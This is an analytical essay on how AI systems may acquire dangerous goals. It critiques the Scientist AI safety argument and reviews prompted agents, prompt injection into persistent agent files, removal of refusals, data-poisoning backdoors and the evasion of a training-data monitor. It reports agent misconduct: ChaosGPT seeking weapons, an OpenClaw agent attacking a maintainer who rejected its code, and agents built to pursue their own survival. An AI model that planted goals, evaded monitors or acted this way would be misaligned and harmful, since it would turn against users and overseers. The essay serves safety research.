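The argument for a tiny R_shell is that serious harm requires many mistakes in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually damages its users. To let this happen, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users, or 10,000 turns in all. If one in 100 Predictors misjudged any given turn, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that misjudged every turn would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio makes the same point informally in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without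 Solving ELK*, where he says that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ comes almost entirely from assuming that mistakes are independent, which Bengio and colleagues do only for illustration and which the theorem does not depend on. Mistakes often share a cause. A Predictor that had never learned that emotional dependence can be harmful might misjudge all 10,000 turns. If one in 100 Predictors had this gap, the dangerous fraction would be one in 100. Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic misunderstanding should conflict with other things the system has learned, and that training penalizes the inconsistency. Their reply is plausible for emotional dependence, which is well documented, but less plausible for a harm that few people have written about.

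Their appendix shows where a shared cause would enter. Within one band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most

exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how quickly harmful patterns of error become rare as d grows. N is the number of different patterns that would cause the harm, K_μ is any bias towards danger in the initial random networks, and K measures how well the signals available to training, such as error gradients, happen to distinguish dangerous networks. If dΨ were 100 and the other terms added up to 40, the bound would be e⁻⁶⁰, or about one in 10²⁶. Since d is extremely large, the bound looks safely small, but Ψ can fall sharply if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect J. A shared blind spot about a rare subject could be such a direction.

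The theorem's proof is short because it assumes the difficult part, that C_bad is small. The reason to expect this is that nothing in training points towards dangerous Predictors. But among networks with a given error, training finds some kinds much more easily than others. If general-purpose planning were an efficient way to predict people, training might favour networks that contain it, and dangerous Predictors might be more common among those networks. C_bad could then be large without any reward for causing harm.

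The starting point is also less reassuring than it sounds. R_shell describes the Predictors you would find by drawing network weights at random until one draw had low error, and a commenter on the 2025 post said that people do not consider this procedure safer than ordinary training. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad in practice. Testers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but they could not confirm it by finding none.

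### The guardrail in numbers

The guardrail compares the predicted probability of H if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds that answer. It does so in log-odds, where

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and it withholds the answer whenever release would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more.

Suppose α is 1 and an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%. The log-odds would rise by about 1.1, from −6.9 to −5.8, so the guardrail would block the answer. An answer that raised the probability to only 0.165% would add 0.5 and pass. Log-odds are useful for rare disasters because tripling a small risk raises them substantially, but the same threshold allows larger percentage-point increases in the risk of common harms. An answer that raised the risk from 30% to 50% would add only 0.85 and also pass.

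A sequence of answers is harder to control than a single answer. Suppose that ten answers each add 0.5 to the log-odds of harm, and each passes the guardrail. If the effects add up, the total rise is 5, which multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, and raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 13%. Giving the guardrail a record of past answers would not necessarily help. When it reviews the tenth answer, the first nine are already out, so it compares a world with nine releases to a world with ten.

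Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate assumption, that even a perfect Predictor behind the guardrail would keep the total rise over a whole deployment below A_safe. This does not follow from the rule for single answers. More computing power could not secure it either, because it concerns Pₙ itself, the target of training. One remedy would be to divide a fixed allowance among the answers. With a total allowance of 1 and ten planned answers, each could add at most 0.1, and together they would raise the risk from 0.1% to at most about 0.27%. But the designers would need to know how many answers to expect and how their effects combine, and Bengio and colleagues leave that to future work.

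The rule also depends on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe. If a hospital relies on the system to warn of dangerous drug interactions, withholding an answer could harm patients, and the designers would have to work out the threshold differently.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecaster can change events just by publishing a forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI estimates the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the estimate to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints p, the actual probability becomes

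f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Printing a forecast of 30% makes the real figure about 25%, so the forecast is wrong. But forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if printed. Accuracy alone cannot determine which of these three to print, and the choice could decide whether the bank survives.

Rewarding the forecaster for accuracy can make this worse. Statisticians usually score forecasts with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports honest beliefs. The logarithmic score, for instance, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts affect outcomes, every strictly proper rule has cases in which the best-scoring forecast differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once it is public. In the bank example, the best logarithmic score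 comes from printing about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely. Near-certain events are easy to score well on, so a forecaster trained this way in the real world would learn to cause the run.

Better scoring rules help only partly. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one, provided the forecaster's influence is bounded. They prove this is impossible for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

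Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by never scoring the Predictor on the effects of its published forecasts. The Predictor treats "the newspaper prints 90%" as a possible action and estimates its effects, as it would for any other action. The question then has one right answer for each forecast that might be printed. The scaffold chooses which forecast to print using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. In the bank example, it would print 10%. If no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can print the one that comes closest to being so.

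This removes the Predictor's incentive, but someone still has to choose between futures. Preferring one where a bank stays solvent is easy to defend. If a poll forecast could help either of two candidates win, the scaffold would need a political preference or a rule for withholding the forecast. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking for a forecast in an imagined world where the system's answer has no effect. A commenter on that post objected that this fails if AI systems collude. Another drawback is that the newspaper's readers do see the forecast, so it describes a different world from theirs.

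Repeated training could also produce self-fulfilling forecasts, even if the forecaster has no incentive to manipulate. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining a forecaster on the results of its previous forecasts leads to self-consistent ones. In the bank example, forecasts that start just above 60% drift up to 90%, and those that start just below 60% drift down to 10%. Successive versions of the Predictor might behave similarly, since each could learn from a world that the previous version's forecasts had influenced. Training the Predictor to recognize the effects of published forecasts should reduce this risk, but the safety argument covers only a single training run.

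### Optimizers inside the network

Training a network to predict could also give it an internal goal other than prediction. A network trained to predict chess masters' moves might learn to search for good moves, because that is an efficient way to predict them. Researchers call such a learned search process an inner optimizer, and its objective may differ from the training objective. In the worst case for the Predictor, an inner optimizer would answer accurately throughout training and then understate the harm of certain actions after release.

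Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound applies however the errors arise. An inner optimizer that caused serious harm would have to understate risk across many related questions. Training penalizes those errors and gives no reward for their effects. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. They also require safety questions to make up a minimum share of training.

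However, the penalty could be very small. If safety questions made up 1% of training and the optimizer distorted one in 1,000 of them, the errors would affect one training question in 100,000. Removing them would barely improve the overall score. A network without memory could also still recognize from a question's wording that the question comes from a live system.

The Explainer offers another check. The system can support an answer with a chain of statements, each with its own probability, and a chain that leads to a false conclusion should contain a step that training penalizes. But a network may contain information that never appears in its statements. Getting a network to report everything it has learned is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, and Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved it. In his talk on the subject, Bengio offers a weaker guarantee, that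 the system's confident answers would be trustworthy even though it might not report everything it has learned.

Two commenters on the 2025 post disagreed about how likely all this is. The one who raised the objection about collusion suggested that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might apply what it had learned to its own situation. The one who described the spectrum of training methods replied that a powerful agent is worrying because it chooses its outputs to bring about an outcome, so it would change them if people planned to respond differently. A predictor's answers depend on something like truth, which doesn't depend on what people plan to do. This distinction is close to Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, and it explains why a predictor that meets its specification would not be an agent. The bound is meant to address whether training would meet that specification.

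### Hypotheses with hidden agendas

Even a perfect Predictor might inherit a goal from its target. Pₙ averages over hypotheses about where the records came from. One of these might be that a strategic agent produced the records and kept them accurate up to some date to mislead anyone who relied on them later. That hypothesis could fit every past record as well as one in which the source is honest, in which case the data could not rule it out.

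A hidden agenda takes extra words or code to describe, and under a standard simplicity prior each additional bit halves a hypothesis's initial weight. A deceptive hypothesis that needs ten more bits than the honest one would start with 1/1,024 of its weight. Averaging the predictions by weight then limits the deceptive hypothesis's influence. If the honest hypothesis gave an action a 30% chance of causing harm and the deceptive one gave it no chance, the combined estimate would still be 29.97%.

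A deceptive hypothesis would have to dominate the average to matter much. Bengio and colleagues argue that people could detect such dominance by asking the system for its leading explanations of the data. Pₙ can also model a malicious agent without being malicious itself. Bengio and colleagues add that a system that believed such an agent existed would predict the harm the agent would do, and the guardrail would become more cautious.

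The part about caution holds only if the hypothesis predicts the harm openly. A hypothesis that predicted safety and had 99% of the weight would reduce the 30% estimate to 0.3%. The bound would not reveal this error, because it measures danger by Pₙ's own estimates. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many extra bits a hidden agenda adds to a hypothesis, which nobody knows. Much of the Predictor's data comes from people pursuing goals, so the true explanation must describe goal-directed behaviour anyway, and a malicious version might not be much longer. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has rigged the prior or the data to favour such a hypothesis.

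### What the guarantee excludes

The safety argument does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, even if they do serious damage. It also does not cover deliberate misuse. An accurate answer about how to grow a dangerous pathogen could be more harmful than a false one. The guardrail might block such an answer, but it is separate software, so someone with a copy of the Predictor could run the Predictor without it.

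Bengio and colleagues also exclude prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system reads. They expect their design to give some protection, because a line such as "ignore previous instructions" would reach the Predictor as a record that someone wrote those words. An attacker who could corrupt the conversion of text into records, or a large part of the training data, might still succeed.

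The guarantee also does not cover the safety of agents built around the Predictor, which may be the most important exclusion for the question of other routes to dangerous goals. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold's criteria to be explicit and open to audit, but an auditor can read a goal without foreseeing what the agent will do to achieve it. *AI Safety* therefore proposes surrounding the Predictor with independent checks, monitoring, and controls over an agent's tools and permissions.

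The bound also does not cover several Predictors that interact. If ten companies each ran a system that raised the log-odds of the same disaster by up to the limit of 1, the combined rise could be as much as 10. That is enough to take a risk of 0.1% to about 96%, even though each system would pass on its own.

Finally, the argument applies only while training follows the rules. A later owner who fine-tuned the Predictor on how well its answers worked out for customers would bring back the selection for consequences that the original training excluded. Customers could have a similar effect without any retraining by choosing among finished Predictors based on the results they got.

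## Goals supplied by users through prompts and agent software

People can give an AI system a goal after training, without changing its weights, by writing the goal into a prompt, a settings file or the code that runs the model. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument for the Predictor does not cover agents built this way, which hobbyists as well as companies now make in large numbers.

### The loop that makes a predictor an agent

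In an agent loop, the scaffold gives the model a goal, prompts it for the next action, carries out that action and feeds back the result. A predictor that returns only probabilities cannot propose an action in words as a chat model can, so the scaffold also needs a list of possible actions, which could come from a person, a language model or a simple program. It then uses the predictor to estimate how likely the goal is after each action.

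Suppose a landowner plans to burn off some dry grass, and E is the event that the fire spreads to the neighbouring forest. Action A is to light the grass on a windy afternoon, and action B is to light it on a still, damp morning. The predictor gives E a probability of 0.8 after A and 0.1 after B. If the loop's instruction is to prevent E, it picks B. If an arsonist changes the instruction to bringing E about, it picks A. The predictor and its two probabilities are the same in both cases. The arsonist's goal is only in the loop's code, where changing one word makes the program choose the action with the highest probability of E instead of the lowest.

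Feedback makes the loop more effective than a single forecast. If the fire goes out, the scaffold reports this and the loop starts another attempt. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 99.2% of the time.

Feedback also gives the loop a memory that the Predictor lacks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that feeding the Predictor's outputs and new observations into the next question would turn it into an agent.

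A user could instead ask what some agent would do to reach the goal, and then do it. The predicted step will be clumsy if the question describes a clumsy vandal, but may be good if it describes an expert. Bengio and colleagues also warn about asking for whole plans. Picking the plans with the highest probability could resemble reward maximization closely enough to bring back some of its dangers, even though the system never received a reward.

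### Harmful goals given on purpose

In April 2023, someone told Auto-GPT, an open-source loop of this kind, to destroy humanity. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, Auto-GPT's user supplied only a high-level goal, and a language model planned and carried out the steps. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user named the agent ChaosGPT and described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its goals were to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, manipulate people and become immortal. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, save files, run code and contact other GPT agents.

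Futurism reported that at each step the model wrote down its thoughts, reasoning, a plan and a criticism of the plan. It searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union detonated in 1961. It concluded that it would need more power to get one, and that the way to gain power was to win people over on Twitter. It posted a few hostile tweets and achieved nothing else.

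ChaosGPT's goal of destroying humanity was in its prompt. When it asked another agent, running on GPT-3.5, for help, that agent replied that it stood for peace, and it still would not help after ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming. The two agents apparently ran on the same kind of model and differed mainly in their prompts. Science fiction in the training text may have shaped how ChaosGPT played its part.

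ChaosGPT was harmless because GPT-3.5 was a weak agent. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that once AI can cause severe harm, only one person has to ask it to. Much then depends on whether the model refuses, and whether a model refuses a request in conversation is a poor predictor of whether it will refuse as an agent.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on harmful requests from AgentHarm, a set of tests for the misuse of agents, presenting the requests in several ways. Qwen3-32B refused 96.8% of the requests when it had to answer in text. A prompt that encouraged it to use tools but offered none made no difference. It refused 81.1% when it could see the relevant tools but was told to answer in words, and 29.5% when it was told to use the tools.

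All eight models refused less often when instructed to act than in plain conversation, with refusal rates falling by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%, and Gemma-4-12B's from 93.5% to 78.0%. The models are fairly small, and the researchers switched off their step-by-step reasoning where they could. The researchers used an AI judge to score the conversations but scored tool use by whether the model called the harmful function, so some of the gap may come from this difference in scoring.

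Larger commercial models can be just as inconsistent, and the same model can refuse nearly everything in one setting and nothing in another. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested eight models from American companies on challenges aimed at American infrastructure. In one set of trials, six of them refused at most 5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never refused. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time. In another set of results from the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact rates matter less than how much they varied between settings.

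### Careless goals

Most users do not want to hurt anyone; they set up an agent for ordinary work and leave the details to it. Many use OpenClaw, software introduced in November 2025 that keeps an agent running on a computer the user controls. The user describes the agent in plain-text files. SOUL.md sets out its persona and limits, AGENTS.md gives its operating rules, and HEARTBEAT.md contains a checklist for the runs it makes at intervals to look for work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that OpenClaw inserts these files into the model's context on every turn. Anyone who edits SOUL.md therefore changes how the agent behaves the next time it acts.

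These instructions can have a large effect on an agent's behavior. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026), thirteen OpenClaw agents ran for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents. Four of them used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in the instructions in their SOUL.md files. The agent instructed to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, while the one instructed to explain things averaged 261. A contrarian agent used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with about 3 for the quiet agent. When the researchers kept the files the same and tried four other models, the average length varied only from 96 to 216 words.

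The comparison was somewhat biased towards finding an effect from the SOUL.md files, because the researchers chose personalities that were as different as possible, ran one agent of each kind, and reminded each to follow its file. They also measured style, and differences in style, such as talkativeness, don't show that an agent is dangerous.

Willison (2026) reported a more worrying case that began in February 2026. An OpenClaw agent offered a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, turned it down. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him for prejudice.

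The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The operator had told the agent, MJ Rathbun, to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to champion free speech and not to back down when it was right. The file also included an instruction not to be obnoxious, and nothing in the file suggested attacking anyone. The operator denies ordering the post or reading it before publication.

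Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh estimates on The Shamblog a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

If the agent did act without direction, its aim of contributing code and its attitude of never backing down came from the prompt. The model added the idea of shaming the person who said no, perhaps from the many online quarrels in its training text. The case therefore falls between a goal supplied by the prompt and imitation triggered by a prompt.

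Two details suggest that the files did much to shape the agent's character. The operator switched between models from several companies, so that character did not depend on any one model. The file also included an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not backing down had appeared or changed. If the agent wrote them, its goals changed over days or weeks through edits to a text file, with no change to any model's weights.

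A user can also be careless by leaving out a fact. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 ordinary errands for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, a colleague emails to ask for a spa booking for Mei Lin. To notice the danger, the agent has to combine information from two pages. One shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C, and the other shows that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

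General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When the user's instruction included one sentence stating the hazard, the range fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. The agents had almost always opened the pages they needed. One version of DeepSeek often noted the conflict in its reasoning but still confirmed the booking.

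Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol caused the harm in at most 3.6% of runs, partly because they did less overall. In three of the five configurations that Zhou and colleagues tested, these models finished only 24.2% to 65.5% of the matching harmless errands, while the general-purpose models above finished more than 90%. GPT-6.1-sol at low reasoning effort came closest to being both safe and useful, causing harm in 3.6% of runs and finishing 83.6% of the harmless errands.

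None of these agents was trying to hurt Mei. The request itself called for her to be in that hot tub, so the harm came from the request rather than from a sub-goal that the agent added, and a different request would have removed it.

### Survival as a condition of running

Some designers now write self-preservation, the standard example of an unintended goal, into agent software. Conway Research's *Automaton*, which appeared in February 2026, is software for an agent that has to pay for its own computing. On its first run, the agent creates a cryptocurrency wallet and starts work on a "genesis prompt" from its creator. The software then assigns the agent to one of four tiers based on its balance. In the normal tier, the agent uses a leading model. When money runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks. In the critical tier, it does as little computing as possible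 and looks for any source of revenue, and it stops running if its balance reaches zero.

The agent's goal of survival comes from the text the model reads, not just from the rule that the agent stops when its balance reaches zero. A model that was indifferent to stopping would let the balance fall. But on every turn the model reads its balance and survival tier, and the agent's built-in constitution includes an instruction to earn its existence. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, observed that the agent is designed to survive rather than to complete tasks. Even if the genesis prompt asked only for a poem about the weather each morning, the agent would still have to look for paying customers to keep running.

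One could test how much of this aim comes from the software by running the same model on the same genesis prompt, but without the payment rule and the text about survival. If the agent stopped looking for money, the software would have supplied the aim. If it still tried to keep itself running, the model's training would be the more likely source.

Conway Research did include a safeguard. The constitution, which the agent cannot edit, ranks never harming anyone above survival and requires the agent to accept death before breaking that law. But the model still has to follow the constitution when its money is nearly gone and its other instructions are to find revenue. The experiments on refusal are a reason not to assume it will.

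Christopher reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. Christopher adds that Conway's computing marketplace remained unverified at any meaningful scale. The Automaton therefore shows that people will deliberately give agents a survival goal, but it doesn't show that these agents can support themselves. If many could, competition among them would be another danger.

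### Goals planted by third parties

An agent that reads email and web pages also reads text from people who have no authority over it. Its language model receives this text and the user's request as one stream, and has to work out whose instructions to follow. Prompt injection exploits this. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains white text on a white background telling AI readers to book a room immediately. If the agent complies, it pursues a goal that neither its user nor its developer chose.

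Files that persist between sessions make the problem worse. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying agents, reports that OpenClaw stores SOUL.md and its file of accumulated knowledge, MEMORY.md, as plain text and loads both when it starts. An attacker who can change these files, whether through injected text, a malicious add-on or direct access to the computer, can permanently change the agent's behaviour. The hotel's hidden line could tell the agent to record that its owner always prefers this hotel. A week later, the agent would load that note as if it had learned the preference from its owner. Neither deleting the web page nor retraining the model would then remove the goal, because it is stored in the file.

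*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) divides an OpenClaw agent's persistent files into capability, identity and knowledge, and finds ways for an attacker to plant material in each. The capability files can contain programs that run on the computer without the model inspecting them, so better judgement in the model would not stop such an attack.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) examines agents that periodically wake up and read things without a request, when the user may not be watching. Its test agents had five personas, ranging from sceptical to bold. The bold persona's file included a stock response to warnings, "Life's too short to play it safe!" A user might choose that persona for its tone without realizing that it could also make the agent easier to manipulate.

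One defence is to train models to give the user's words more weight than anything they read. Zhou and colleagues found that agents already tend to do this, since the same warning stopped them far more often when it was in the user's instruction than when it was on the screen. That tendency should help against hidden instructions, but it also makes agents more likely to ignore important facts, such as the advice Mei had received. A developer cannot solve the problem by telling the model to disregard what it reads, because most of its work depends on using that information.

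### The objection that the AI is only a tool

When assigning blame, it is sensible to say that all of these goals belong to people and that the AI has no more of a goal than a hammer does. The person who set up ChaosGPT was responsible for it, and Shambaugh was right to want an explanation from MJ Rathbun's operator.

The comparison to a tool is less convincing as a description of what the system does. If the effects of A and B were swapped, and the predictor knew it, the arsonist's loop would switch to lighting the grass on the damp morning, whereas a hammer comes down the same way whatever is underneath it. The loop therefore passes Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. It also meets Bengio and colleagues' definition of goal-directedness, because it favours one outcome and could just as easily have favoured the opposite.

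The loop can also run without its user's attention. MJ Rathbun's operator left it running for six days after the attack, and the Automaton's makers advertise that it requires no human operator. The tool view fits deliberate misuse best, since the user wants the harm. It fits less well when a careless request leads to something the user didn't want, or when the user is the victim of a planted goal.

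### The objection that obedience comes from training

A more serious objection is that a prompt works only because the model was trained to follow instructions. A base model given ChaosGPT's goals might have continued the text as a short story or a news report. On this view, every prompted goal depends on training by imitation and reward.

That explains well why a chat model is ready to act, but not what goal it pursues. Auto-GPT was originally meant to develop business ideas. The same training that made GPT-3.5 useful for this task also made it search for nuclear weapons when the prompt changed.

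The forest fire example is even harder to reconcile with the objection because it doesn't involve an obedient model. The predictor only estimates how likely a fire is to spread. The arsonist supplies the goal, and separate code pursues it by selecting the option with the highest estimate and acting on it. Training contributed knowledge about wind and dry grass. The system would still pursue the harmful goal if that training involved neither reward maximization nor human imitation, so this is a separate route by the removal test.

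Training can also teach a model to refuse harmful goals. Rodríguez and colleagues found differences among models that suggest some developers have done this much better than others, but access to tools weakened the effect in every model they tested.

A pure predictor has no preference against forest fires, so it gives an arsonist the same accurate answer it gives a landowner. Without some safeguard outside the network, a goal-free predictor could be easier to use for harm than a chat model that has learned to refuse.

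### Keeping a predictor from becoming an agent

Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could turn their system into an agent, deliberately or by accident. Their main technical answer is a guardrail, which they say must be at least as capable as the AI it guards so that the AI cannot easily get around it.

The guardrail has difficulty because an arsonist and a careful landowner want the same information. Suppose 100 people ask about burning grass, and one of them is an arsonist. A fire has an 80% chance of spreading under option A and a 10% chance under option B. Without the forecast, each person would choose at random, so each fire would have a 45% chance of spreading. With the forecast, the arsonist chooses A and the other 99 choose B, so the average chance falls to 10.7%. A guardrail that cannot tell the users apart would predict that releasing the forecast reduces harm and would release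 it, even though this raises the arsonist's chance of success from 45% to 80%.

That is probably the right decision for grass fires, but it would be the wrong one for something like a pathogen, where one success could be a catastrophe. The operator would have to withhold such answers from everyone or find out who is asking and why.

That requires controlling access to the Predictor. Anyone with a copy of its weights could leave out the guardrail, so the operator would have to keep the weights secure and offer answers only through a service it can monitor. The operator would also have to protect the scaffold. The Predictor may be protected if it treats a hidden instruction only as a record that someone wrote it, but this doesn't protect the file that holds the scaffold's goal. An attacker who changed "lowest" to "highest" in the landowner's code would reverse what the system does, even though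 the Predictor's answers would remain accurate.

Bengio and colleagues also look to law and international treaties, but they do not expect those to be fully effective either. They suggest that humanity may one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself, because hostile actors could convert a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent. This is awkward for their proposal, since much of its appeal is that it avoids building such agents. But they would first use the Scientist AI to study whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible.

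All of this assumes that people can choose whether to build an agent. A commenter on the forum post announcing the 2025 proposal agreed that people can choose to build one but doubted that they can easily avoid doing so. They thought some kind of agent can arise by accident whenever a consistent process connects a predictor's answers to the world, even without feedback. For example, every insurer in a region might refuse to cover any house with a predicted fire risk above 5%. Nobody intended to build an agent, but the insurers and the predictor together would steer towards fewer payouts and could leave whole towns uninsured.

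The commenter who described the spectrum of training methods argued that having the choice is itself an important difference, since the owner of a predictor can decline to put it in a loop. This argument is persuasive for one careful laboratory but much less so for everyone with access to the predictor, because many people who can run an agent do. Wilson and colleagues report that Moltbook had more than 200,000 verified agents by May 2026, though a Tsinghua University study that Shambaugh cites on The Shamblog estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the apparent agent activity there.

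The predictor design has one clear advantage, which is that any goal someone adds to it is in code or text that a person can read. A regulator could find and delete the insurers' 5% rule in an afternoon, which nobody can yet do with a goal in a network's weights. But this only helps if someone checks the code or text. MJ Rathbun's goals were in a short file of plain English, and its operator did not know when some of the lines had been added.

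## Harmful goals introduced by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, where a goal is much harder to find than in a prompt or a line of code, from which it can be deleted. Fine-tuning is also cheap compared with pre-training, and people outside the company that built a model can do it. They can download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, or pay for a service that fine-tunes a closed model on their own data.

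Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, plant an aim that stays hidden until a trigger appears, or make a model harmful on many subjects even when the training data covered only one. These effects have different causes, and only some of them give the model a goal.

### Removing refusals

A chat model that refuses to help with a crime is often able to help, but its developer trained it to refuse. Further training can undo this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on small amounts of data weakened refusals, even when the data was harmless. A shop that fine-tuned a model on polite answers about deliveries might accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

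Many people deliberately remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, according to *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Abliteration removes the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to refusing, so the model agrees to almost anything. It is an edit to the weights and not strictly fine-tuning, but it has much the same effect. People have downloaded some of these models millions of times.

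Removing a model's refusals takes away an obstacle to the goals that users supply in prompts. It does not by itself give the model a harmful aim, so it is not a separate route to dangerous goals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned some models to comply with harmful requests and others to write insecure code. The models trained to comply did so, but showed no comparable misbehaviour elsewhere. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests, yet gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

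### Planting a hidden aim

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a name or an odd phrase. An attacker plants one by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour, a form of data poisoning. For example, a model that checks invoices could approve every invoice from one supplier and check the rest properly. Ordinary testing would miss this unless the test invoices happened to include some from that supplier.

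The attacker may not need to control much of the data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, however much clean data there was. They also found cases where the poison barely works without clean data, so adding clean data can make an attack more effective.

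In the main experiment, researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on twenty times as many lists from the German-instructed model, with none from the ordinary model, produced German at most 4% of the time.

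Surprisingly, a preference for German can pass from a teacher model to a student through lists of numbers. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and it requires both models to start from the same weights. The effect of adding clean data is more general, since Clarke and colleagues also found it with old-fashioned bird names taken straight from a book, without a teacher model.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the cause of the German ambiguous. Every one of them has both the number task and the name Michael, so training can link the trait to either. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change to the model, and the result never shows in conversation because conversations don't involve continuing lists. The clean lists have the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the likelier cause. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that the new copy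 picks up is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind raises it to 76%.

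Clarke and colleagues chose those constants for illustration, so the closeness to the observed 72% means little. The formula also doesn't explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. But it does explain why the backdoor disappeared when the researchers removed the names, and why it failed to form when general instructions replaced all the clean lists.

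The same thing happened with a more worrying trait, misalignment. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at small graded tasks, under a prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. When honest answers under an ordinary prompt made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7% under the grading-script prompt but was only 4.5% under the ordinary one. These are small models, and the figures come from the worst point in each training run. Still, a company could test a suspicious batch of data by itself, find almost nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by mixing the batch with good data.

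Reading the data might not help either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write fine-tuning examples meant to corrupt a small research model without alerting an automated monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The setup deliberately favoured Claude, since a real attacker usually couldn't practise against the monitor and a developer would have other defences. But an insider might have access to the monitor, as might an AI system that helps prepare training data.

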